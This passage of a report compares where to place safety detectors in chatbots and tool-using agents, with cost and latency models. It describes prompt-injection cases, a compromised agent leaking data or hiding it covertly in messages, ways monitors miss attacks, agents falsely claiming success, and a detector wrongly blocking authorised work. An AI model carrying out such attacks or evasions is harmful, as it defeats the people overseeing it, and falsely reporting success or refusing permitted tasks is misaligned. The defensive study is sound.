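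PIPES screens the listing before the agent reads it. It divides a tool's response into parts, and an LLM judge checks whether each part contains the kind of information that belongs there and whether it contradicts a more trusted source. For example, tags should describe food, not announce ratings, and they shouldn't contradict the platform's own rating field. For structured data, the developers write down in advance what each field is for and who controls it. Emails and web pages can contain almost anything, so there the judge also uses what the agent has done so far. If the agent opened an inbox to find a GitHub login code, the judge checks that the email contains a code and comes from GitHub. PIPES removes the parts that fail and passes the rest to the agent.

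Kariyappa and colleagues tested PIPES on 195 attack cases in six sets of tasks. An attacking model had ten attempts at each case, and after every failure it could read the reasoning of both the agent and the defence. When the agent ran on Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, the average attack success rate over the six sets was 84.7% without a defence and 2.3% with PIPES. With GPT-5.6 Luna, another OpenAI model, the rates were 21.6% and 1.1%. PIPES did not reduce the agents' average performance on ordinary tasks.

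The reviewer of tool calls let through 21.0% of attacks with Gemma and 14.8% with Luna. With Gemma, it let through 38.6% on three task sets from VitaBench, which covers deliveries, local services and travel bookings, but only 3.3% on three sets from AgentDyn. PIPES let through 2.8% and 1.7% on the same sets. A likely reason for the reviewer's weaker results on VitaBench is that the attacks there aimed at actions close to what the user wanted, such as an order from the wrong shop, which look normal when they reach the reviewer. On AgentDyn, Gemma completed 80% of its ordinary tasks with the reviewer, compared with 97% without a defence and 100% with PIPES.

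Checking tool results is not enough by itself, though, because what a detector looks for matters at least as much as where it is placed. PromptArmor also checks tool results, looking for planted instructions and removing them. It let through 33.7% of attacks on Gemma, more than the reviewer of tool calls did. On AgentDyn it missed almost half.

PIPES also had information that the reviewer of tool calls lacked. Kariyappa and colleagues gave it descriptions of what each field should contain, which they had prepared from the tools' documentation and samples of harmless data. The reviewer had only the user's request, the recent history and the proposed call. They did not test a reviewer that also had the descriptions, so some of the gap may be due to better information rather than PIPES's position. They also built the VitaBench attacks around the weakness that PIPES addresses. Each AgentDyn set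 had only 20 attacks, so a single case moves its result by five percentage points. PIPES also doesn't establish whether a claim is true, so if the platform's own rating field is wrong, the false rating passes.

### Tool calls, before they run

A detector at the tool call reads the action the model is about to take, and is the last check that can stop it. It can block the call whether the cause is a planted instruction that the previous check missed, a malicious user or the model's own mistake. If the action is irreversible, such as a payment, no later check can replace this one.

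By this time, however, the model has read any planted text and may be working towards the wrong goal. Blocking one call does not remove that text from its input. Kachuee and colleagues report a run in which a user's message asked an agent to research and summarise recent advances in quantum computing. An attacker had added an instruction to call a tool that steals a researcher's identity. MAS-Guard blocked the message at the prompt stage, so the theft failed but the agent did no research. ToolSafe, which checks tool calls, let the message through and blocked the call to the malicious tool, but the agent had already replaced its original plan and never returned to it. A third defence only marked the message as untrusted. With that warning, the agent avoided the malicious tool and completed one of the two steps in the real task.

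None of the three produced the summary, though all count as successes if the only measure is whether the attack worked. The researchers chose this one run because the defences behaved differently, so it cannot show which approach is better on average. It does show why operators should measure what an agent finishes after a check triggers. An agent is more likely to finish if the check removes only the bad part of a message or tool result, as PIPES does with tool results, than if it rejects all of it.

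What a check can see at this stage also depends on how the developer builds it. MAS-Guard's judge for tool calls reads the conversation and the proposed tool's name and description, but not the arguments of the current call. It decides whether the kind of action fits the user's task, and if it doesn't, the system asks the user to confirm. In the invoice example, this judge would accept an email to accounts as a sensible next step, but it couldn't directly detect that the address belonged to the supplier. To detect that, a check needs the arguments and preferably a record of where each one came from, like the one Chinaei's monitor keeps.

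Some platforms limit the information a check receives. In Amazon Bedrock Agents, a managed service, Amazon runs the loop between the model and its tools. Developers supply a function that carries out each tool call, and Matsuzaki describes this function as the main place to put a check inside the loop. By his account, it receives the details of the current call but not the conversation history. A check there can refuse an address that is not on a list or filter what the tool returns, but it cannot judge whether the call makes sense given the earlier conversation. In his demonstration, the check recognised a secret key in the tool's output after the agent had followed a planted instruction. Matsuzaki's employer sells a product for developers who run the loop themselves, so it benefits if managed services look limited. Developers can find out what their own platform provides by reading its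 documentation for the function's input and recording what the function receives in a test run.

A developer on such a platform can still check the user's request before handing it over and the final answer when it comes back, but can't check the steps in between, where the agent decides what to do.

### The reply, with the whole run behind it

Just before delivery, a detector can have the draft reply along with every tool call and result that led to it, which is more than is available at any earlier stage. Some harm appears only at this point. In another run that Kachuee and colleagues published, a user asked a team of agents for a short program, and an agent that an attacker had compromised added a code comment naming a real person as the author. The request was harmless and the program worked, so neither gave any sign of the leak. MAS-Guard found the name in the message that the compromised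 agent was about to send to the others. Blocking that message also kept the name from spreading, because one agent's reply is the next agent's prompt. Another defence rewrote the message to contain only code, but the comment was part of the code and survived.

*AgentDoG 1.5* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) places its only check just before the agent's reply. The researchers trained small language models to read the complete record of an agent's run and decide whether it was safe. They argue that some failures become clear only after several steps, each of which would pass a check by itself. For example, reading a private file and sending an email may both be part of the task, but emailing the file's contents to a stranger is not. They also note that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and checking each one would slow it down. Agent frameworks differ in where they allow a check, but the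 common ones all allow one just before the reply.

A check on the reply runs after every tool has already run, so Liu and colleagues limited their main test to cases where they judged that blocking the reply could still prevent the harm. They kept 35 cases from CIK-Bench, a collection of attacks on personal agents, because many of the others do their damage earlier, through the agent's actions. From the AgentHazard benchmark, they used only attempts to extract hidden instructions and similar internal information.

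On those 35 CIK-Bench cases, unsafe replies reached the user 33 times without a check and 15 times with the larger of the two AgentDoG models. The number also fell on AgentHazard, from 109 of 260 to 70, and on a third benchmark, ClawSafety, from nine of 16 to three. Llama Guard, an older detector from Meta that uses a shorter format, did slightly better on CIK-Bench, with 14 unsafe replies, but stopped none on AgentHazard. So the wide view helped, but many unsafe replies still got through in cases selected to suit this stage.

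In ClawSafety, a case counts as unsafe if the agent's final reply reports that it has completed a harmful financial action. If the agent has already moved the money, blocking the reply hides the report but doesn't reverse the transfer, and may delay the user finding out. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their check cannot fully prevent harm from earlier actions. They recommend adding checks on selected tool calls, limits on what the agent may do, and human approval for risky steps.

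A check with a wide view can still give the wrong verdict, too. Kachuee and colleagues also ran AgentDoG 1.5 on agents that were still working. In one harmless run, a user asked for five department names from a company database and authorised the agents to email them to the internal audit office. AgentDoG allowed the database query but blocked the message passing the names to the email agent, which then emailed the auditors that the data was unavailable. Across all their tests with GPT-5.6 Terra, AgentDoG 1.5 reduced successful attacks from 27.1% to 19.1%, but the agents' score on ordinary tasks fell from 50.0% to 37.7%. MAS-Guard, which has separate checks for prompts, tool results, tool calls and messages between agents, reduced successful attacks to 4.8%, with a task score of 48.4%.

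### Review after delivery

At the review stage, a reviewer can see the most, because they can compare the run with later events and with other conversations from the same account. This matters when an attacker spreads a project over many requests that each look innocent. Review also allows time for a human to read carefully or for a slow detector to run.

Review after an exchange can't stop that exchange. The operator can still suspend the account, withdraw an exemption or replace a stolen key, and can use the case to improve the earlier detectors. A quick reviewer can reverse some actions, such as a change to a backed-up file, but not a sent email. Review is therefore more useful when harm comes from repeated use than when it comes from a single reply or action.

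The table shows how the view and the remaining options change along the path.

| Stage | What the detector can use | What it can still prevent | What is past stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The user's message and earlier turns | The entire run | Nothing in this request |
| Retrieved content or tool result | The returned content, its source if known, and the run so far | Anything the model would do after reading the content | The fetch and any side effects of the tool |
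| Generation | The prompt and the reply so far, as text or as internal states | The rest of the reply | Text the user has already received, and earlier tool actions |
| Tool call | The proposed action, with its arguments and the history if the developer or platform supplies them | That action | Earlier actions, and the model's exposure to planted text |
| Reply | The draft reply and the full record of the run | Delivery of the reply | Every tool action, and the computation spent |
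| Review after delivery | The full record, later events and other conversations | Repeat attempts and further use of the account | The reply, and any action that the operator cannot reverse |

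## How is the stage chosen once delay and cost are counted?

A check that has enough information and runs in time can still be a bad choice, because it makes users wait, uses computing power and turns away some people who did nothing wrong. The wait depends on the check's stage and on how the developer schedules the check.

### Four ways to run a check

A blocking check must finish before the model starts. A parallel check starts at the same time as the model, so it delays users only if the model has its first word ready before the check finishes. A buffered check examines the reply in batches of tokens, and the system holds back each batch until the detector passes it. An after-delivery check runs once the user has the reply.

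Let d be the time the detector needs for a verdict, T the time the model needs to produce its first token, r the number of tokens it writes per second and k the number of tokens in a batch. The delay before the user sees any text grows by:

- blocking: d
- parallel: max(0, d − T)
- buffered: k / r
- after delivery: 0

Suppose a classifier takes 0.3 seconds and the model takes 0.5 seconds to start, then writes 50 tokens a second. Blocking the model until the classifier finishes adds 0.3 seconds. Running them in parallel adds nothing, because the verdict arrives before the first word. With an LLM judge that takes 2 seconds, blocking adds 2 seconds and running in parallel adds 1.5. Buffering 50 tokens of output adds 1 second, buffering 200 adds 4, and holding back a whole 600-token reply adds 12.

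A buffer also adds the time the detector takes to check each batch. If the model keeps writing during the check, the user notices this delay only on the first batch and at the very end, provided the detector finishes each batch before the next is full. A judge that needs 2 seconds per batch cannot keep up with 50-token batches that arrive every second, and it would finish checking a 600-token reply 13 seconds after the model had finished writing it.

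In OpenAI's library for building agents, prompt checks run in parallel with the model by default. According to the documentation, the model may therefore have used tokens or run tools before a check triggers. The wasted tokens hardly matter, because if the check flags one request in a thousand, the system throws away at most about 0.1% of the model's work. Tool calls matter much more, because an agent that makes its first call after 1.2 seconds can send an email before a check that takes 2 seconds finishes.

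OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends blocking when starting the agent would be too expensive or risky, and running in parallel when speed matters more. A developer can also combine the two by starting the model immediately but holding the first tool call until the prompt check returns its result. In this example, the agent would wait 0.8 seconds instead of 2.

Buffers can have a similar problem if they release text before checking it. The NeMo Guardrails library normally holds back the whole reply until it passes the output checks, as NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* explains. Developers can switch to checking in batches, which NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* sets by default to 200 tokens each, plus the last 50 tokens of the previous batch for context. By default, the library also sends each batch to the user before checking it. The check can then cut the reply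 short, but the user has already received the text that triggered it. Developers who want each batch held until it passes have to turn this option off.

Smaller batches shorten the wait but require more checks, each with less context. For a 600-token reply, NVIDIA's default settings need three checks that process 700 tokens in total. Its low-latency settings, with batches of 50 tokens and 20 tokens of context, need 12 checks that process 820 tokens. NVIDIA warns that 128-token batches can miss a violation that runs from one batch into the next. An exchange classifier avoids this problem because it processes the prompt and the whole reply so far.

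### Forty tool calls

For an agent, the delay of one check matters less than the number of checks. *AgentDoG 1.5* puts its only check just before the reply partly for this reason, and its timing data show how much waiting that choice avoids. On the AgentHazard cases, the larger AgentDoG model took 0.30 seconds to produce its first token and 0.0207 seconds for each token after that, and its average output was 493 tokens long. One verdict therefore took about

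0.30 + 493 × 0.0207 ≈ 10.5 seconds

If a task has 40 tool calls, running the detector before each one adds seven minutes. The table compares this with using faster detectors and with checking only the calls that change something, assuming six of the 40 do.

| Detector | One verdict | 6 calls | 40 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit rules, as in Chinaei's monitor | Under 0.001 s | Under 0.01 s | Under 0.04 s |
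| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion weights) | 0.14 s | 0.8 s | 5.4 s |
| AgentDoG 1.5 (0.8 billion weights) | 5.5 s | 33 s | 220 s |
| AgentDoG 1.5 (4 billion weights) | 10.5 s | 63 s | 420 s |

Llama Guard is larger than the AgentDoG models but much faster, because it answers in three tokens. A language model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one at a time, and the AgentDoG models write an analysis before the judgement. *AgentDoG 1.5* calls its delay practical and notes that the first token arrives in under a second. That figure is misleading here, because the system cannot release the reply until the judgement arrives about ten seconds later. Llama Guard's speed did not help in these cases, because it stopped none of the unsafe replies.

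The number of tokens the detector reads can grow even faster than the delay. Suppose a run makes 40 calls and each adds 500 tokens to the record. A single check at the end reads 20,000 tokens. Checking after every call, starting from the beginning of the record each time, reads 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 410,000 tokens, more than 20 times as many. Storing the detector's intermediate results avoids most of this rereading.

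False alarms also add up. If each check wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless calls and the errors are independent, 40 checks interrupt 3.9% of harmless tasks (1 − 0.999⁴⁰), while six checks interrupt 0.6%.

### What each kind of detector costs to run

Cunningham and colleagues estimate compute by counting arithmetic operations. A language model needs roughly two operations per weight for every token it processes, so a separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion. For a probe on Gemma 3 27B, they assume 46 layers with 4,096 numbers each. A linear probe that reads all of these needs

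2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

The classifier needs about 21,000 times as many operations as the probe. By the same rule, the 27-billion-weight model needs 54 billion, so the classifier adds about 15% to the compute and the probe adds 0.0007%. The rule leaves out the extra work that long conversations require, so it underestimates the compute the classifier needs for them.

These percentages affect what a company will deploy. The first version of Anthropic's classifiers added 23% to the compute, and Cunningham and colleagues say that this overhead and the refusal rate limited its use. Their final system uses about a fortieth of the compute of the exchange classifier alone, mainly because a probe runs on all traffic and the separate classifier runs only on the 5.5% that the probe escalates.

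Operation counts do not measure how long users wait, so Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) timed detectors in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*. They sent 2,000 prompts one at a time to Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, and had it write a single token for each. They then added either a probe or a separate guard model that had to finish before Llama started.

| Set-up | Average time per prompt | Peak GPU memory |
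|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 26 ms | 6.5 GB |
| With the simplest probe | 30 ms | 6.5 GB |
| With the largest probe | 40 ms | 7.0 GB |
| After ToxicChat-T5 (0.78 billion weights) | 88 ms | 8.0 GB |
| After WildGuard (7 billion weights) | 100 ms | 21.1 GB |
| After Llama Guard 3 (8 billion weights) | 123 ms | 22.8 GB |

The largest probe has 35 million weights. By the two-operations rule, it should add about 1% to the model's work, but it added 52% to the time. Operators therefore need to time a probe on their own hardware and with many simultaneous requests, which this test did not include.

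Guard models' speed disadvantage also depends on whether they run before the main model or in parallel with it. Llama Guard added 97 ms. In parallel with a model that starts responding in 26 ms, it would add about 70 ms, and with a larger model that takes half a second to start, it would add no delay, though it would still use the extra memory and compute.

On WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, Meyoyan and Del Corro's largest probe had an F1 score of 88.6, close to WildGuard's 88.9. F1 is high only if a detector catches most harmful cases and most of its flags are correct. On ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot prompts, the probe scored 84.5 after training on ToxicChat's own examples but only 72.9 after training on WildGuardMix. Meyoyan and Del Corro warn that probes may fail silently on new kinds of harm, and that a separate guard model may still be necessary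 where threats change quickly. So using a probe may save compute but miss more unfamiliar attacks.

### The expected loss per request

To compare placements, an operator needs misses, false alarms, waiting and compute in the same unit. The expected loss per request, in money, is

L = b·H·[1 − c(1 − m)] + (1 − b)·f·R + v·D + q

where

- b is the base rate, c the coverage, m the miss rate and f the false-positive rate
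- H is the average cost of one harmful case that gets through
- R is the cost of one wrongful refusal
- v is the cost of making a user wait one second
- D is the delay the check adds, in seconds
- q is the cost of the compute for checking one request

The operator picks the placement with the smallest L. Cases that the detector recognises only after the damage is done count towards m, so the same detector can have a higher miss rate at a later stage.

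The base rate b and the cost of harm H are the hardest inputs to estimate, but comparing two placements requires only their product, not each value separately. If moving a check raises the share of harmful cases it stops by Δ, the move is worthwhile when b·H·Δ is greater than the extra cost of false alarms, waiting and compute. An operator that doesn't know b·H exactly may still know whether it is large enough to justify the move.

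When a harm is very hard to put a monetary value on, such as help with a biological weapon, an operator can set the share of harmful cases it is willing to let through and choose the cheapest placement that meets this limit. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, made in partnership with NVIDIA, describes the goal this way. It also advises operators to favour whichever error does less harm in their product, so a clinical tool should accept more false alarms than a creative-writing app.

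### Three deployments

All the inputs in this comparison are assumptions. Each check has a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A second of waiting costs $0.001, and a classifier costs $0.10 per million tokens it reads. A false alarm costs $0.50 in the first two products and $5 for the agent, where it interrupts a longer task. The model starts replying after 0.5 seconds and writes 50 tokens a second. A classifier takes 0.3 seconds on a prompt or a set of documents and 0.1 seconds on a batch of the reply.

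One in 10,000 requests to the chat assistant is harmful, and each harmful request causes $500 of harm, so the expected harm without a check is $50 per 1,000 requests. The prompt detector misses 30% of harmful cases, the buffered exchange classifier 10% and a check on the completed reply 8%. Review after delivery prevents 20% of the harm by stopping repeat attempts.

The document-retrieval assistant answers questions using files, some of them written by outsiders, and cannot change anything. One request in 5,000 is harmful, and each harmful request costs $200, which averages $40 per 1,000 requests. A planted document causes 90% of these cases, and the user causes the rest. The document detector misses 20% of the planted documents that reach it. The exchange classifier stops 90% of the cases caused by users but only 45% of those caused by documents, because an answer based on a false document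 looks like any other answer.

The agent can send email and make payments. One task in 2,000 is harmful and causes a $5,000 loss, which averages $2,500 per 1,000 tasks. Each task has 40 tool calls, of which 34 only read and six change something. The harm is visible in the prompt in 30% of harmful cases and in the tool results in 60%. An LLM judge can check either the tool calls or the reply, and each verdict takes 10 seconds and costs $0.01. The judge recognises 85% of harmful cases if it checks only the six calls that change something, and 88% if it checks all 40. It also recognises 85% from the reply, but by then only a fifth of the harm can still be prevented.

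The table gives the resulting losses in dollars per 1,000 requests or tasks.

| Placement | Harmful cases stopped | Remaining harm | False alarms | Waiting | Compute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chat:** prompt, in parallel | 70% | 15.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.05 | 15.55 |
| Chat: generation, 50-token buffer | 90% | 5.00 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.11 | **6.71** |
| Chat: whole 600-token reply held | 92% | 4.00 | 0.50 | 12.10 | 0.11 | 16.71 |
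| Chat: review after delivery | 20% | 40.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.11 | 40.61 |
| **Retrieval:** prompt, in parallel | 7% | 37.20 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.05 | 37.75 |
| Retrieval: documents, blocking | 72% | 11.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | **12.40** |
| Retrieval: generation, 50-token buffer | 49.5% | 20.20 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.51 | 22.31 |
| **Agent:** prompt, in parallel | 21% | 1,975 | 5 | 0 | 0.05 | 1,980 |
| Agent: 34 tool results, blocking | 48% | 1,300 | 167 | 10 | 2 | 1,479 |
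| Agent: six tool calls, blocking | 85% | 375 | 30 | 60 | 60 | **525** |
| Agent: all 40 tool calls, blocking | 88% | 300 | 196 | 400 | 400 | 1,296 |
| Agent: reply | 17% | 2,075 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 2,100 |

In the chat assistant, the buffered check is the better choice because stopping another 20% of harmful cases is worth $10, while the extra waiting and compute cost $1.16. The prompt check would be cheaper if a lower base rate reduced expected harm from $50 to below $5.80 per 1,000 requests, which means fewer than one harmful request in about 86,000. NVIDIA's option of showing text before checking it would save $1.10 in waiting, so holding the text back is worthwhile if it stops at least 2.2% of harmful cases that would otherwise get through.

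In the retrieval assistant, checking the documents is the best choice, mainly because they cause 90% of the harmful cases. If they caused less than about 70%, the buffered check on the reply would be the better choice, because it also covers harmful requests from users. The reply check would also be better if the document detector missed more than about 47% of the planted documents. PromptArmor, which also checks tool results, missed almost that share of the attacks on AgentDyn.

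For the agent, the check is best placed at the tool call, but only for the six calls that change something. Extending it to all 40 calls would prevent another $75 of harm but add $846 in costs from false alarms, waiting and compute. OpenAI similarly advises developers to put the check next to the tool that causes the side effect. In its library, prompt checks run only for the first agent in a chain and output checks only for the agent that writes the final answer, so neither would cover a payment made by an agent in the middle.

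The result for the agent would change if its actions were easier to undo. If at least 94% of the harm were still preventable at the reply stage, one check there would cost less than six checks on tool calls. An agent that only prepares drafts might meet that threshold, and so might one running inside a system like Kairos, which can defer the effects of an agent's actions until a judge has reviewed them. The prompt check would be the cheapest if a harmful task cost less than about $450 instead of $5,000.

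An operator can also use the formula to decide whether to check another stage. Adding the tool-result check to the agent's tool-call check would cost another $179 per 1,000 tasks. The added check pays for itself if the harmful tasks it stops, counting only those the tool-call check misses, make up at least 7.2% of all harmful tasks. The tool-call check misses 15% of harmful tasks, so the added check would have to catch almost half of those.

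### "Check as early as possible" and "check last"

Neither piece of advice leads to the best stage in any of the three deployments. The earliest check, on the prompt, ranks second for chat, last for retrieval and fourth out of five for the agent. It ranks low for retrieval and the agent because most of the harmful material in those deployments is not in the prompt.

Checking early saves the cost of running the model, as Artificial Analysis points out, but only on requests that the check blocks. The saving is therefore substantial only for a service under heavy attack or one whose requests are very expensive to run.

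A better argument for a parallel prompt check is its low cost. In the chat assistant it costs $0.55 per 1,000 requests, so it pays for itself if it stops just over 1% of the harm. It can therefore be a good addition to a later check if it catches cases the later check would miss, but it is a poor substitute for one.

Checking last gives the detector the most information, but in the chat assistant the extra information is worth only $1 more than the buffered check, while the extra waiting costs $11. For the agent, the reply check is the worst of the five placements because most of the damage has already happened by then. Checking last works better when nothing takes effect before the check, or when replies are short. If a customer-service bot's replies are 50 tokens long, holding back the whole reply takes no longer than filling one 50-token buffer.

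## When does one stage need more than one detector?

Each placement in that comparison had a single detector. Many products have several at one stage, and Cloudera's fixed sequence runs five checks before the model starts. Each check adds false alarms, delay and maintenance, so an operator needs a reason for every one. Any of five conditions can justify adding a detector.

### Five conditions

Two hazards at the same stage may need different evidence. Before the invoice assistant sends an email, its operator may want to check whether the text contains a secret key and whether the email serves the user's request. A pattern can find the key in the text alone, but a detector needs the conversation to judge whether the email serves the request. Meta had this problem with PromptGuard, a small classifier that reads prompts and tool results. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues,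 2025) explains that the first version looked for both crude jailbreak phrasing and subtler attempts to redirect an agent. It raised too many false alarms because it had no information about the user's goal. Meta limited the second version to explicit jailbreaks and left the subtler attempts to an LLM judge that reads the whole run.

Some failures are best detected with arithmetic. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes a fixed check that recalculates the total an agent reports from its tool results and confirms that the agent made every required call. It caught 60% of failures and raised no false alarms in 63 chances, while a statistical monitor caught 54% with a false-positive rate of 17%. The fixed check can't detect errors in the tool results themselves, which have to be checked against an outside source.

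Content also comes in different forms, and a detector can't check a form it can't read. Chennabasappa and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that copies a database query from a popular web post. The post isn't malicious, so PromptGuard finds no planted instruction, but the code is insecure. CodeShield, which analyses code in several programming languages, rejects the agent's version until the agent writes a safe one. Neither detector could inspect an image.

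A second detector may catch what the first one misses. This is the usual argument for adding a detector, and it needs the most careful testing. For example, if an attacker plants an instruction in a travel review in wording that PromptGuard does not detect, the judge can still flag the agent when it stops planning the trip and starts summarising the user's chat history.

Screening inputs with a fast, inexpensive detector can also make a slower or more expensive one practical. CodeShield's first step takes about 60 milliseconds and settles about 90% of inputs, and the rest go to a deeper analysis that takes about 300 milliseconds. The average is roughly 60 + 0.1 × 300 = 90 milliseconds. In the agent deployment above, extending the judge from six tool calls to all 40 would have prevented $75 of harm per 1,000 tasks at a cost of $846. An inexpensive first detector could make the extension worthwhile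 if it sent the judge fewer than 9% of the other 34 calls and wrongly cleared none of the harmful ones.

The slower detector also has to be better at detection than the faster one. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares two ways to find agents that claim success after failing a task. A simple text classifier took 1.19 milliseconds and an LLM judge took about 4,000. When each could flag 5% of runs, the classifier found 51% of the false claims and the judge found 6%. Combining their scores helped only a little.

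Finally, different findings may call for different responses. If the email to accounts contains a card number, the system can mask the number and send the rest. If the recipient is new, it can hold the email for approval. Because a mistaken response costs more in some cases than in others, each response needs its own threshold. The system should act when the chance of harm is above R / (R + H), where R is the cost of acting by mistake and H is the cost of letting a harmful case through. For a leak that would cost $50, a needless mask might cost $0.10 and a needless block $5, so masking is right above a 0.2% chance of harm, but blocking only above 9%. A single score for both findings can't have a threshold that suits both. One model can return a separate score for each, so this condition sometimes calls for a second output rather than a second detector.

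*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) placed three rule-based checks at the tool call. They look for bad arguments, required calls that the agent skipped, and irrelevant or repeated calls. A check can pass the call, block it or return a correction, such as the name of a missing argument. After a correction, the agent tries again. If it runs out of attempts, the system blocks the call and alerts a human. The checks recovered 19.9% of failures with a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Many of these failures were ordinary mistakes, for which a correction is more useful than a refusal.

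### What the second detector has to catch

Suppose the system blocks a case if either detector flags it. A second detector then reduces harm only through the cases that the first lets through. Its gain per request is

b · m₁ · (1 − s) · H

where b and H are the base rate and average harm as before, m₁ is the first detector's miss rate, and s is the chance that the second detector also misses a harmful case, given that the first did. The gain has to exceed the added cost:

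(1 − b) · f′ · R + v · D′ + q′ + u

Here f′ is the share of harmless requests that only the second detector flags, D′ and q′ are the extra delay and compute, and u is the upkeep cost per request. As before, R is the cost of a wrongful refusal and v is the cost of one second of waiting.

In the agent deployment, the judge that checks the six calls that change something misses 15% of harmful tasks. That leaves $375 of harm per 1,000 tasks, so a second detector could save at most that amount. The table uses the same assumed prices as before and leaves out upkeep.

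| Added to the tool-call judge | Cost per 1,000 tasks | Share of the judge's misses it must catch |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rules on the same six calls | $30 | 8% |
| A second judge, run in parallel | $90 | 24% |
| A second judge, run after the first | $150 | 40% |
| A classifier on the 34 tool results | $179 | 48% |

To get the share in the last column, the operator has to run both detectors on the same harmful cases and count how many of the judge's misses the second one catches. The second detector's own miss rate isn't enough, because a detector that misses 10% of all harmful cases might miss 10% of the judge's misses or all of them.

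### Rules and judges on 560 dangerous actions

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, did this count for tool calls, using 560 actions that a check should block, such as deleting a database or exposing a credential. Four LLM judges and a set of 174 text patterns each gave a verdict on every action. Yang built the four possible stacks of three judges, added one more detector to each, and counted the dangerous actions that only the added detector stopped. In the figures below, passing an action to a human does not count as stopping it.

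The four stacks let through 98 cases between them, counting a case again for each stack that missed it.

| Added to three judges | Miss rate alone | Further cases caught, over four stacks | Share of the 98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 86 | 88% |
| Rule layer with an extra pack of cloud rules | 11.1% | 86 | 88% |
| Fourth judge | 13.3% | 22 | 22% |
| Blocklist of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 | 9% |

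The rule layer and the fourth judge were about equally accurate alone, but the rule layer caught almost four times as many cases that the other judges had missed. If escalations count as caught, its lead shrinks to 31 against 21. The extra pack reduced the rule layer's own miss rate by a fifth but added nothing to the combined system, because the judges had already caught those cases. The blocklist missed six out of seven dangerous actions, yet it caught nine cases that three judges had let through.

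With these shares, the rule layer would save about $330 per 1,000 tasks in the agent deployment, at a cost of $30. A judge that caught 22% would save $82, which is less than it would cost even if it ran in parallel. That estimate is probably too pessimistic for an operator with only one judge, because three judges have already caught many of the cases that a fourth could catch. In one of Yang's pairs, the second judge caught 30 of the first one's 59 misses, counting escalations as caught. At that rate, a second judge would save about $190 and pay for itself, though its net saving would be smaller than the rule layer's.

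False alarms could outweigh the benefit of adding the rules. On two of Yang's three collections, the rule layer flagged 17 of 246 harmless actions, or 6.9%. At that rate on each of the agent's six calls, it would interrupt 35% of harmless tasks and cost about $1,750 per 1,000 tasks. The rules are worth adding only if they wrongly flag less than about 1.1% of calls. Everyday traffic should produce fewer false alarms, because some of Yang's harmless actions were deliberately difficult. An operator would have to measure the actual rate in a shadow deployment.

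The 88% may also be too high for unfamiliar traffic. Developers had tuned or corrected the rule layer on two of the three collections. On the third, which covers cloud systems and other areas its default rules weren't written for, the rule layer missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions. On 558 risky code snippets from another research team, it missed 77%, and the judges missed between 60% and 73%. Yang also didn't test against an attacker who adapted to the stack, and someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them.

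Yang advises choosing detectors that work in different ways and then measuring the assembled stack. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) makes the same point about jailbreak defences, arguing that testing each defence separately does not measure the stack's robustness.

### LlamaFirewall

Meta's LlamaFirewall, an open-source system that the company uses in production, has one detector for each of three hazards. PromptGuard checks the prompt and the tool results for jailbreak phrasing. AlignmentCheck, the LLM judge from the travel example, compares the agent's reasoning and actions with the user's goal. CodeShield checks for insecure code. AlignmentCheck and CodeShield can share a later stage because both check what the agent produces, though they look for different hazards in different forms of content.

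Chennabasappa and colleagues measured the two detectors of prompt injection separately and together, using recorded runs of ten models on AgentDojo.

| Detectors | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

PromptGuard alone stopped 57% of the attacks that would have succeeded, but only 39% of those that AlignmentCheck missed. AlignmentCheck alone stopped about 84%, which is close to the 85% assumed for the tool-call judge, so the example can use these figures. Adding PromptGuard is still justified, because catching 39% of the judge's misses would save about $150 per 1,000 tasks, while interrupting an extra 0.4% of tasks would cost about $20.

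These figures probably overstate how well both detectors work. All the attacks used a single template, and nobody rewrote them to get past the detectors. An attack also counted as stopped if either detector flagged the run at any point, even after the attack had succeeded. A live system would need the flag to come before the harmful call.

### Ten parts behind one outgoing message

Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, puts far more detectors at a single point. The threat is a compromised agent that hides stolen data in normal-looking messages to permitted addresses. The data could come from any file or tool, but it has to leave in a message, so all outgoing text passes through one hook, where the surrounding software hands each message to the monitor before sending it.

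| Role | Parts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 3 | Block credentials and data marked as sensitive; estimate how much hidden data a message could hold; flag near-copies of earlier messages |
| Disrupt | 4 | Put the text into a standard form, remove irregular spacing and punctuation, standardise the wording, and have a language model rephrase the message |
| Constrain | 3 | Add random delays, limit the rate and volume of messages, and send filler traffic |

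Only three of the ten parts are detectors in the sense used here. The disrupting parts rewrite a message whether or not anything looks wrong with it. Rewriting suits a hazard that detectors can't reliably find, as long as it keeps the message's meaning.

Nine of the parts run on each message in a fixed order, and the filler traffic runs alongside them. Standardising the text comes first, so that every later part works on a clean version. The detectors run next, before the heavier rewriting, which would destroy the evidence they measure. Limits on timing and volume come last, once the content is final. Each part can pass, rewrite, delay or cancel the message.

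The parts share an allowance for each destination, which limits the possible hidden data sent there and refills at a fixed rate. One detector estimates the hidden data in each message and subtracts that amount from the allowance. Once the allowance is empty, the part that limits volume delays or cancels suspicious messages. A series of messages can therefore reach the limit even if each one looks acceptable, which would not happen with ten separate filters.

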